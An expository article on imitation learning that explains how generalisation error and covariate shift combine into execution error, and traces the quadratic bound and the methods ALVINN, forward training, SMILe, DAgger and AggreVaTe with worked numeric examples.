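# Covariate shift and generalisation error in imitation learning

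## Imitation learning and its two errors

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm by remote control, a computer logs each situation and the person's response, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those responses. The method suits tasks that people find easier to show than to define. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, where demonstrating a good grasp is simple but designing a numerical score that produces good grasps can be hard.

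A program that learns this way can fail for two reasons. It may predict the expert's actions imperfectly even in situations that the expert meets. Its mistakes may also lead it into situations that the expert never met, where the recordings don't show what to do. Each failure makes the other worse, and much of the theory of imitation learning concerns how far researchers can study them separately.

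### Basic terms

Suppose a computer steers a car to keep it in its lane on a country road. Ten times a second, it reads the *state* s, which here consists of the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and the curve of the road ahead. It then picks an *action*: steer left, hold straight or steer right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in one run of the task, so a one-minute drive has H = 600.

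The human driver is the expert and follows the policy π*. The learner follows π̂, the policy the algorithm has fitted. A *demonstration* is one complete drive by the expert, stored as a sequence of states and actions, and n is the number of demonstrations. Fifty drives give 30,000 state-action pairs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also allows the expert to be a scripted controller or a previously trained policy. The expert does not have to perform well, because the theory compares the learner with whatever produced the demonstrations.

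*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's recorded action from the state. If the choice is among left, straight and right, the algorithm raises the policy's probability of choosing the recorded action. If the action is a continuous steering angle, it usually reduces the squared distance between the predicted and recorded angles. Ideally the algorithm would minimise the expected error over every state the expert might visit, but nobody can compute that expectation, so, as Santana explains, it minimises the average error over the recorded pairs. The learner never drives the car during this training. Although the method is simple, Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control.

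### The error as a sum

In any given state, the learner has some probability of choosing a different action from the expert. One can average that probability over three collections of states. The *training error* is the average over the states in the training data. The *on-expert error* is the expected value on fresh states from new drives by the expert. The error on the learner's own states is the average over the states that the car reaches when the learner steers. A simple identity connects them:

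error on the learner's own states = training error + (on-expert error − training error) + (error on the learner's own states − on-expert error)

The first bracket is the *generalisation gap*. The second measures the effect of *covariate shift*, the difference between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits. The equation is exact because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities.

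Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert driver in 0.5% of the training states, 2% of the states on new expert drives, and 9% of the states it reaches when it does the driving. The 9% consists of the 0.5% error on the training states, 1.5 percentage points added on new expert drives, and 7 more added when the learner drives. Over 600 steps, a test on new expert drives would predict 12 wrong choices, but the car would make 54. Engineers can estimate the 2% by keeping some demonstrations out of training. To estimate the 9%, they have to let the car drive, and they need someone who can say what the expert would have done in the states it reaches.

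The three terms are not independent, because the policy also determines which states enter the last average. Any retraining that narrows the generalisation gap also changes where the car goes, and therefore changes the shift. If π̂ equals π*, both drivers visit the same states equally often and the shift is zero. Otherwise, the on-expert error alone does not determine the size of the shift. Of two policies with a 2% error, one may steer slightly left and right at random and stay in its lane, while the other makes all its errors at a single bend and leaves the road there on every drive. The shift can even be negative, because a car that takes a wrong turn on to a long straight road may match the expert's actions almost perfectly from then on.

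*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that has to stop at a yellow light and whose inputs include its own previous action. A human driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one very well and the learner comes to rely on it. This works on recordings, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake leads the learner to brake again at the next step, and the car keeps braking.

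Real robots show the same divergence. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then measured their error on the training demonstrations and on 25 held-out demonstrations, and their success in 930 runs on the arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The arm never left its rest position in 96% of that policy's runs. Its training demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved. When Cowling cut out the pauses, matched models went from 2 successes in 40 runs to 34 in 70.

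The resting arm in that failure is a familiar state, because the untrimmed demonstrations begin with the arm at rest. The learner stays there for the whole run, while the expert leaves after a moment. Covariate shift therefore includes visiting familiar states more or less often than the expert does, as well as visiting new ones.

Cowling's ranking across policies needs some care because he scored them over action sequences of different lengths, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. Two pretrained robot models, SmolVLA and π0.5, were scored over the same length. With 200 demonstrations, they had nearly equal held-out errors (4.98 and 5.11) but succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs, respectively. Almost all of the difference came from runs in which SmolVLA failed to start. Among the runs in which its arm moved, lower held-out error was closely associated with success.

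*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a robot that moves chess pieces, reports a similar mismatch from 1,000 simulated trials per model. With 100 demonstrations, the model with the lowest loss on held-out data appeared early in training and never succeeded. With further training, the loss more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%.

Such curves do not quite prove that on-expert error can rise while performance improves. Many current policies generate an action by starting from random noise and correcting it in stages, and their loss scores the corrections rather than the final action. In Cowling's experiments, the held-out loss of such policies rose two- to five-fold during training while their action error fell by up to 29%. However, Park and Levine found in simulation that success kept rising after the action error had levelled off. They suggest that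 an overfitted policy may follow the nearest recorded path closely and so stay among states the expert visited. If so, a larger generalisation gap can come with a smaller shift, but their evidence is indirect so far.

### Two ambiguous terms

Papers use "generalisation error" for two quantities. Foster and colleagues mean the on-expert error, which is 2% in the invented example. Others mean the on-expert error minus the training error, which is 1.5%; *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) defines its "generalization gap" this way. The two agree only when the training error is zero. The distinction matters when reading a theorem, because a policy that fits its training data badly can have no gap and still be wrong most of the time.

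*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) calls the on-expert error "expert-distribution error". *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) uses squared distances and calls it "excess risk".

"Covariate shift" is also ambiguous. In statistics, it means that the inputs change between training and use while the rule linking each input to its correct answer stays the same. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the difference between the expert's states and the learner's, which the learner's own actions cause. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for a difference between the environment where the learner acts and the one that produced the expert's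 data. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise studies changes in measurements and dynamics.

For the car, such changes would be a new camera or an icy road. We can distinguish the two causes by having the expert drive again. If the unfamiliar states disappear, the learner caused them; if they remain, the environment has changed. Ice may also change which action is correct, and then the problem is no longer covariate shift in the statistical sense. Both causes can be present in one experiment, as in Cowling's, where the test bench was dimmer than the room where he had recorded the demonstrations. The classical theorems assume a fixed environment, so all of the shift in them comes from the learner.

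### The error as a product

Counting disagreements gives a twitch on an empty straight the same weight as a swerve at a cliff edge. Most theorems therefore use a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, for instance 1 whenever the car is out of its lane. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π. The *execution error*, J(π̂) − J(π*), is how much worse the learner does than the expert when the learner acts by itself for a whole task. If the cost is 1 for each disagreement, Spencer and colleagues write the execution error as H times the error on the learner's own states. In the invented example that is 600 × 9%, or 54.

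For other costs, theorists usually prove an inequality:

execution error ≤ amplification factor × on-expert error

The *amplification factor* accounts for all the possible effects of covariate shift. In the standard result, which Foster and colleagues restate in terms of rewards rather than costs, the factor is about R × H, where R is the largest possible total cost of a run and H is the number of steps. If each step can cost up to 1, then R = H and the factor is H², the classical quadratic bound.

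The product is useful because its two parts can be studied separately, and researchers who improve one can often keep an existing result for the other. Supervised learning theory gives the on-expert error, and analysis of the task gives the factor that multiplies it. For a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert, Foster and colleagues put the on-expert error at roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by n. Zhang and colleagues take the same two steps for linear control systems, first bounding the one-step error on the expert's states and then converting it into a bound on how far the learner's path strays from the expert's.

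The sum is exact, but its last term is unknown until the learner has driven. Using the product avoids that requirement but loses precision, because the product allows for the worst case. With H = 600 and an on-expert error of 2%, the quadratic bound is 7,200, although the cost of a run cannot exceed 600. The bound is informative only when the on-expert error is below 1/H, here about 0.17%.

*Compounding error* is execution error that grows faster with the horizon than separate one-step mistakes would explain. A large amplification factor allows compounding but does not prove that it happens.

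### The performance difference lemma

The amplification factor comes from the performance difference lemma, an identity that holds for any two policies. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, trace the lemma to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) is an early example of its use in imitation learning.

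In a drive of H steps, the expert can steer for the first k steps and the learner for the rest. The learner steers throughout when k = 0, and the expert does when k = H. Raising k by one changes who steers at a single step. The H differences in cost between successive values of k add up to the whole execution error.

To write this down, let Qₕ^π(s, a) be the expected cost from step h to the end of the run if the car is in state s, takes action a, and policy π drives from then on. For deterministic policies the result is:

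J(π̂) − J(π*) = Σₕ E[ Qₕ^π̂(s, π̂(s)) − Qₕ^π̂(s, π*(s)) ], averaging over the **expert's** states at step h

Here the expert has driven up to step h and the learner drives afterwards, so the formula combines the expert's states with the learner's future costs. One can also let the learner start and the expert finish. The same argument then gives:

J(π̂) − J(π*) = Σₕ E[ Qₕ^π*(s, π̂(s)) − Qₕ^π*(s, π*(s)) ], averaging over the **learner's** states at step h

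Both are equalities, so they must agree. An invented example illustrates this. A car makes three decisions and is always either in its lane or on the verge. Each step that ends on the verge has a cost of 1. The expert can steer back into the lane from anywhere and never makes a mistake. The learner has a 10% chance of steering out of the lane at each step, and once on the verge it stays there.

| Step | Error rate on the expert's states | Cost of an error if the learner drives on | Product | Error rate on the learner's states | Cost of an error if the expert takes over | Product |
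|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.71 | 0.271 | 10% | 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.90 | 0.190 | 19% | 1 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.100 | 27.1% | 1 | 0.271 |
| Total | | | 0.561 | | | 0.561 |

Measured on the expert's states, the error rate stays at 10%, but an early error does a lot of damage because the learner cannot undo it. Measured on the learner's states, every error does the same damage, but errors become more frequent as the car spends more time on the verge. Covariate shift appears in the damage per error in the first case and in the error rate in the second.

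The two versions require different data. The demonstrations already contain the expert's states, so the error rate on those states can be estimated offline. The learner's future costs are harder to estimate because they depend on the learned policy and on what the car does after it leaves the recorded states. Theorists therefore replace these costs with an upper bound. A single disagreement can add at most R to the cost of a run, and using R for each of the H terms gives the factor R × H from above. In the three-step task, this bound is 3 × 3 × 10% = 0.9, compared with a true value of 0.561.

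Continuous actions such as steering angles need a different limit on the error, because two angles almost never agree exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the average distance between learner and expert shrinks as 1/n while the learner still disagrees with the expert practically everywhere. If the learner's future cost changes by at most L for each unit of change in the action, the execution error is at most L times the sum of the distances between the learner's and expert's actions along the expert's run.

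The version on the learner's states uses the expert's future costs, which are often much smaller because a competent driver soon corrects a bad turn of the wheel. A bound on these costs is called *recoverability*, written μ. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) gives both bounds, with a factor of H for disagreements on the expert's states and μ for disagreements on the learner's.

To use the smaller factor, however, one has to measure error in the states the learner visits. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Of Moments and Matching* that this requires access to the environment, so that the learner can act in it, and an expert who will say what to do in any state the learner reaches. Methods that measure error in the expert's states need neither. Viano and colleagues point out that each change to the policy during training also changes the states in which its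 error should be measured. Their algorithm avoids this problem by learning the policy for each time step in turn, because the states at step h depend only on earlier decisions.

The two versions are easy to confuse because they have the same left-hand side. Spencer and colleagues restate the quadratic bound from Ross and colleagues (2011) with the learner's state distribution where the original has the expert's. When the error rate is measured on the learner's own states, with a cost of 1 per disagreement, the growth is only linear, as Spencer and colleagues' own formula for the execution error shows.

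### Realisable and misspecified problems

The set of policies that the algorithm searches limits how small the on-expert error can become. A problem is *realisable* if that set contains the expert and *misspecified* otherwise. Foster and colleagues assume realisability for most of their results, as theorists commonly do.

The assumption may not hold in driving. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention hand gestures at junctions, which a human driver can read but a car's perception system may miss. If whether the driver goes or waits depends on a gesture the car misses, no rule based on the car's sensors can match the driver every time. A robot may also be physically unable to copy a human expert, because its joints do not allow every movement of the human body.

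Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the learner's shortfall into three parts. Optimisation error arises when the algorithm fails to find the best policy in its set. Finite-sample error arises from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error is what remains with perfect optimisation and unlimited data. Even in a realisable problem, where the learner could find the expert's policy, optimisation and finite-sample errors can prevent it from doing so.

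In a realisable problem, more demonstrations and better training can push the on-expert error towards zero. Once the learner matches the expert in every state the expert visits, it never leaves those states, so there is no shift, whatever the policy would do elsewhere. In a misspecified problem, the on-expert error may stay above zero. If the car makes errors in 1% of the expert's situations because it cannot detect gestures, a thousand more drives will not remove that 1%, and the amplification factor will still multiply it.

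## 1989–2010: How small prediction errors grow over a task

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) described the first version in *ALVINN*. It took a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder and chose among 45 steering directions. He trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, and it then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He hoped to train later versions on a human driver's steering, but noted that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

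*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes two problems with training on human driving. The first is covariate shift. A person keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. The second problem raises the error on the expert's own states. A long straight stretch produces a run of nearly identical images, and a network trained on them starts to steer straight ahead everywhere and forgets what it had learned about bends.

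Pomerleau dealt with the first problem by using software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off its line. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for each shift. Together with the original image, this gave 15 training examples from one moment of driving. For the second problem, he kept a store of 200 road scenes, in which each new batch of 15 replaced the ten scenes that the network already predicted best and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, both on the stretch where it had trained and on other parts of the same road.

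He reported no comparison with a network trained without the shifted images, so we don't know how much they contributed to this success. The method also needs someone who can work out what the camera would have seen from another position and which way to steer from there. This is manageable when a van is slightly off-centre, but much harder when a robot arm has knocked over a cup.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes the same failure in a racing game, where a linear predictor learned to steer from screen images. The car fell off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra demonstration data fixed this. The predictor's held-out error was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting, and Bagnell considers a linear predictor perfectly adequate for the task.

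### Errors that feed back

Matti Kääriäinen worked out in 2006 how fast such errors can multiply in a problem simpler than driving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) cite his result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which introduced the DAgger algorithm. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, presents a similar problem as a game with two buttons, marked 0 and 1. In each round the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1, and one button is right. In the first round, the right button is the one that matches the picture. In later rounds, it is the matching button if the previous right answer was 0, and the other button if the previous right answer was 1.

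During training, the learner receives the previous right answer as an input. When it plays alone, it has only its own previous answer. Suppose it misapplies the rule with probability ε in each round, independently of the other rounds. After one slip, applying the rule correctly produces wrong answers, until a second slip happens to put things right. If pₕ is the probability of a wrong answer at step h, then

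pₕ = pₕ₋₁(1 − ε) + (1 − pₕ₋₁)ε, with p₀ = 0

A wrong answer arises either from an earlier wrong answer and a correct use of the rule, or from a right answer and a slip. The solution is pₕ = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^h)/2, and adding this up over H steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 28.7. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected number of mistakes would be Hε = 1.

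| Steps H | Mistakes without feedback (Hε) | Mistakes with feedback | H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

The number of mistakes grows roughly as εH²/2 while Hε is small. In a long game it approaches H/2 because the errors begin to cancel one another, as a commenter explains under the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*

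The post also describes how to avoid the feedback by predicting each answer from all the pictures, without using any earlier answer. Separate predictors with an average error of ε then make Hε mistakes in total, although each has more inputs to learn from. This method doesn't remove the feedback in driving, because the car's position depends on its earlier steering whatever inputs the policy uses.

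### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this growth that covers every task with bounded costs. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability ε on the expert's states. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) derives this from the performance difference lemma. A second proof covers the run only up to the first mistake.

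1. Let εₕ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert in the state that the expert reaches at step h. The on-expert error ε is the average of these, so Σₕ εₕ = Hε.
2. Let the expert and the learner drive two copies of the same run, with the same chance events in both. As long as they choose the same actions, they are in the same states. The first disagreement therefore occurs in a state on the expert's run, and the probability that it occurs at step h is at most εₕ.
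3. Assume the worst from there on: the learner pays 1 at every remaining step and the expert pays nothing. The difference is at most H − h + 1.
4. Adding up over the possible times of the first disagreement, the execution error is at most Σₕ εₕ(H − h + 1). Since H − h + 1 is never more than H, this is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

The proof uses nothing about the learner's behaviour after its first mistake, and the demonstrations may contain nothing about it either.

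*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sketches a learner that errs with the same probability at every step and is completely lost after its first error. If that probability is ε = 0.01 and the task has H = 100 steps, the learner loses 37.2 steps on average. The average is lower in the button game, at 28.7, because a second error there repairs the first.

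When the errors are spread evenly over the run, the sum in step 4 is εH(H + 1)/2, only about half of H²ε. The sum reaches the full bound only if the errors come early. Janson's three-state example can be retold as a drive. The car starts at a junction with a right road and a wrong road, and every later step on the wrong road adds 1 to the loss. The learner takes the wrong road with probability Hε and then stays on it. On the right road it makes no mistakes.

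An expert's run contains one step at the junction and H − 1 steps on the right road, so the on-expert error is Hε/H = ε. The execution error is Hε × (H − 1), which is almost H²ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the learner goes wrong on one drive in ten, and its average execution error is 9.9, against a bound of 10. A test on new expert drives would show one wrong choice in a thousand. It would miss the learner's further mistake of staying on the wrong road, because the expert never goes there.

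### A reduction to supervised learning

Theorists call this kind of result a *reduction*, because it turns a solution to one learning problem into a solution to another. The blog post *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions* gives the general form, in which an error of r on the simpler problem implies an error of at most f(r) on the original one. Here the simpler problem is to predict the expert's actions in the states the expert visits, and f(ε) = H²ε.

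The theorem holds for any kind of policy, trained by any algorithm on any number of demonstrations. Generalisation affects the bound only through ε, for which one can substitute any guarantee from supervised learning theory. The factor H² accounts for the effects of covariate shift.

Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, set out what is needed for the substitution. Learning theory gives a sample size that is enough to bring the error below ε with a chosen confidence, provided the examples are independent. Successive states in one drive are not independent, but picking one step at random from each of n drives gives n independent examples.

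With a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert, the standard bound for a finite set requires (ln 1,000,000 + ln 20)/ε examples, or about 16.8/ε, for 95% confidence. To guarantee an execution error of at most 1 over 100 steps, ε has to be 1/H² = 0.0001, which takes about 168,000 drives. If the amplification factor were H instead of H², 1,680 would be enough. Both numbers are pessimistic, because the calculation uses only one step from each drive, but they show how much the extra factor of H increases the data required.

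Judah and colleagues mention a reduction by Syed and Schapire, also from 2010, that is similar to Ross and Bagnell's and allows for stochastic experts. They trace the earlier theory to Khardon, who showed in 1999 that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough to learn many classes of deterministic policies when the class contains the expert's policy.

### Where the factor comes from

The junction example proves that nobody can derive a substantially smaller factor from ε, H and the bound on costs alone. Janson assumes that training returned the policy in the example, so it does not prove that behaviour cloning would ever produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues make this objection to Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example, on which behaviour cloning has no execution error after a single demonstration. The same is true at the junction, because one drive by a deterministic expert shows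 the right road and a learner that copies it never takes the other.

So the bound did not settle whether the extra factor of H comes from the algorithm, the analysis or the problem. Behaviour cloning never trains on the states that its own mistakes produce, and an algorithm that did might do better. The analysis measures the learner only by its average rate of disagreement with the expert, and a different measure of error on the expert's states might need a smaller multiplier. Foster and colleagues removed the extra factor this way in 2024, under certain conditions. Or the factor may come from the task itself, if no method can learn how to recover from a state that the expert has never shown it.

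### Forward training and SMILe

Pomerleau had calculated what the road would look like from an off-centre van. Ross and Bagnell instead changed the algorithm so that the learner reached such states through its own mistakes and the expert supplied the right action there. Both of their methods start with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the learner.

*Forward training* fits a separate policy for each step of the task. The first policy learns from the expert's actions in the starting states. It then takes the first step, and the expert takes over at step 2 to provide training data for the second policy. These two policies take the first two steps to produce the states for training the third, and so on to step H. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states that it will encounter in use, including states caused by earlier mistakes, so it can learn how the expert recovers.

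Under a guarantee from Ross and colleagues that covers this method, the execution error is at most μHε, where ε now stands for the error on the learner's own states and μ is the recoverability bound. Suppose the expert, if placed on the wrong road at the junction, would return to the right one in a single step. The learner may still choose wrongly on one drive in ten, but its second policy has been trained on examples of the expert turning back. If that policy copies the expert's correction perfectly, the average cost falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

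If the expert cannot recover, for example because the wrong road ends in a ditch, μ can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

The method requires H rounds of training, each with the expert present. The one-minute drive with ten decisions a second would need 600 policies. The policy for step 300 is not trained on the data for step 299, although the road looks much the same, and the full policy isn't complete until the last round ends. Bagnell recommends the method only where data are plentiful and the horizon is fixed and short.

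*SMILe*, short for stochastic mixing iterative learning, avoids the separate policies. It begins with a policy that always does what the expert says. In each round, the current policy drives, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the algorithm trains a new policy on those labels. It then adds the new policy to a mixture that includes the expert. At every step of a later drive, the computer randomly picks which member of the mixture will act. Round i moves a probability of α(1 − α)^(i−1) from the expert to the new policy, which leaves the expert with (1 − α)^i. After N rounds, the algorithm drops the expert and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.

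Training can stop after any round, so the length of the task need not be known. But the theory requires very small changes. Ross and colleagues report that, for some classes of problems, the execution error grows almost linearly with H if α is of order 1/H² and N is of order H² log H. With the constants set to 1 and H = 100, α is 0.0001 and N is about 46,000, by which point the expert's share is down to 1%. Forward training would need 100 rounds.

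The finished policy also remains a random mixture of the policies from each round. Each has a smaller share than the one before, so the first, trained only on the expert's states, has the largest. Ross and colleagues warn that some of these policies may be worse than others and that the mixture may be unstable, which is one reason DAgger, their successor to SMILe, trains a single deterministic policy.

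Ross and Bagnell reported improved performance in two video games, Super Tux Kart and Mario Bros. The expert was a person in the first game and a near-optimal planning program in the second. A program can label states for as many rounds as computing time allows. Judah and colleagues consider methods of this kind impractical with human experts because they require so many labels.

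## 2011–2017: Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to produce one ordinary policy in place of forward training's H policies or SMILe's random mixture. For the car on the country road, it works like this:

1. The expert drives a few runs, and a supervised learning algorithm trains a first policy on them.
2. The current policy drives m runs. The expert has no control over the car, but records the right action for every state it reaches.
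3. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After N rounds, the algorithm keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert may control a random share βᵢ of the steps in round i, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with states that later policies will never visit. The average of βᵢ over all rounds has to approach zero as N grows. In the simplest version, the expert controls the steps only in the first round.

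Each policy trains on the states its predecessors visited, although it will visit somewhat different ones. Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, explain why this still works. Each round adds a smaller fraction of the total data, so the policy should eventually change very little between rounds and visit nearly the same states as the one before. The proof uses a theory developed for a different purpose.

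### No-regret online learning

Online learning is a game of N rounds. In round i the learner chooses a policy π̂ᵢ, an opponent then reveals a loss ℓᵢ(π) for every policy, and the learner pays the loss of its choice. The opponent may be malicious, so no algorithm can guarantee a small total. It can guarantee to do almost as well as the best single policy, picked after the game with all the losses known. The difference is the average *regret*:

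γ_N = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π)

A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret falls to zero as N grows, whatever the opponent does.

Follow-the-leader, the obvious strategy of choosing the policy with the smallest total loss so far, can fail badly. Suppose policy A has losses of 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on over successive rounds, while policy B has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. B leads after the first round but has a loss of 1 in the second. A then leads but has a loss of 1 in the third. The strategy incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while either policy alone would have averaged about 0.5.

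This happens because the leader keeps changing sharply from one round to the next. If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, one more round moves the minimum only slightly and the regret shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/N. For a linear policy, squared steering error with a penalty on large weights is strongly convex. DAgger's retraining step is follow-the-leader because it picks the policy that best fits all the data so far.

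Ross and colleagues connected the game to imitation by their choice of loss. They let ℓᵢ(π) be the expected error of policy π on the states that π̂ᵢ visits. What the learner pays in round i is then the error of its current policy on that policy's own states, which behaviour cloning never measures. Rearranging the definition of regret gives:

average error on the learner's own states = error of the best single policy in hindsight + regret

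The smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average, so at least one of the N policies does at least as well as the average on the states it visits.

### The terms of the guarantee

The full theorem also allows for the expert's help during data collection and for the limited number of runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the policies has an error on its own states of at most

ε̂_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N)(k + H Σ βᵢ) + ℓ_max √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN))

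Here ℓ_max is the largest possible loss in one state, k is the last round in which βᵢ exceeds 1/H, and the sum runs over the rounds after k.

| Term | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ε̂_N | The lowest average error that any single policy in the set achieves on all the collected data | The choice of policy set |
| γ_N | Regret on the collected data | Online learning |
| Term with βᵢ | The difference between states reached with and without the expert's help | The data-collection schedule |
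| Square root | The difference between the sampled runs and all possible runs | Standard generalisation theory (the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality) |

Generalisation bounds usually grow with the size of the policy set, but the square-root term does not depend on it. The algorithm chooses π̂ᵢ before round i begins, so the new runs test that policy on new data. The size of the set affects the regret instead. Researchers can therefore replace follow-the-leader with any other no-regret algorithm without changing the rest of the proof.

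With H = 100, ℓ_max = 1 and 95% confidence, reducing the finite-sample term to 1/H takes about 60,000 runs in which the expert labels every state, and the number of runs grows with H². Ross and colleagues used far less data in their experiments, and suggested that strong convexity could reduce the growth to nearly linear in H.

The theorem accounts for misspecification through ε̂_N, which is zero if the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy set. Otherwise, ε̂_N depends on which states the policies reach during training, so nobody can calculate it in advance. If early policies take the car to states where no policy in the set can copy the expert, ε̂_N is large and the theorem, though still true, guarantees little.

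### Recoverability and the cliff edge

So far the guarantee only limits disagreements. *Recoverability*, the bound μ on the cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over afterwards, converts them into costs. Formally, at every step h, in every state s and for every action a,

Qₕ^π*(s, a) − Qₕ^π*(s, π*(s)) ≤ μ

The performance difference lemma, written over the learner's states, has H terms of this form. Each term is zero when the learner and expert agree and at most μ when they disagree. DAgger's theorem gives the fraction ε of the learner's own states in which they disagree. The learner's execution error is then at most μHε, the same bound as for forward training.

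If the cost is 1 for each disagreement, μ is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself. For other costs, μ stays small when the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would otherwise have been in.

Bagnell and colleagues compare a walk across a flat field with one along a mountain ridge. Suppose a walker takes 100 steps and stumbles with probability 0.1% at each. On the field, a stumble incurs a penalty of 1 and the next step is normal, so the average total penalty is 0.1. On the ridge, a walker who stumbles falls and incurs a penalty of 1 for that step and every later one, so the average total is about 4.9. Labels collected after a fall are useless, because the expert cannot climb back up either. Here μ = H, so the guarantee's advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. More data may make a slip less likely, but DAgger cannot reduce the penalty that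 follows one.

### Two games and a handwriting test

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. They trained a linear rule to predict the human player's steering from a 25 × 19-pixel version of the screen. Training ran for 20 rounds, each consisting of one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, since the expert's laps were nearly all alike. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell about twice a lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. Falls were easy to recover from because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

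In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The learner had only 27,152 yes-or-no features describing the screen and its recent history. Each round added 5,000 examples. Behaviour cloning again failed to improve with more expert data. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so it never showed how to get free. DAgger's policy covered an average of 3,030 units of a stage about 4,250 long when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's help, the early policies produced too many examples of Mario stuck in one place.

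The third task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous guess as an input. It resembles the game with two buttons. A classifier that looked at each letter separately read 82% of letters correctly. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. The small gain is unsurprising because only 26 of the 154 inputs depend on an earlier guess.

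### AggreVaTe: costs in place of counts

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, so it can favour a learner that makes one disastrous mistake over one that makes two harmless ones. For example, a walker who steps off a ridge at once and then lies still, as the expert would after falling, disagrees with the expert only once, while a walker who crosses the whole ridge but stumbles twice disagrees twice. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* describes this problem for a car near a cliff and proposes AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate").

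In each run, the learner drives up to a randomly chosen step and tries out an action, and the expert then takes over until the end. The algorithm records the cost from that step onwards, which is an estimate of Q^π*(s, a). It trains the next policy to choose actions with a low expected cost on all the data so far. The guarantee has the same structure as DAgger's:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H(ε_class + γ_N) + a term that vanishes as N grows

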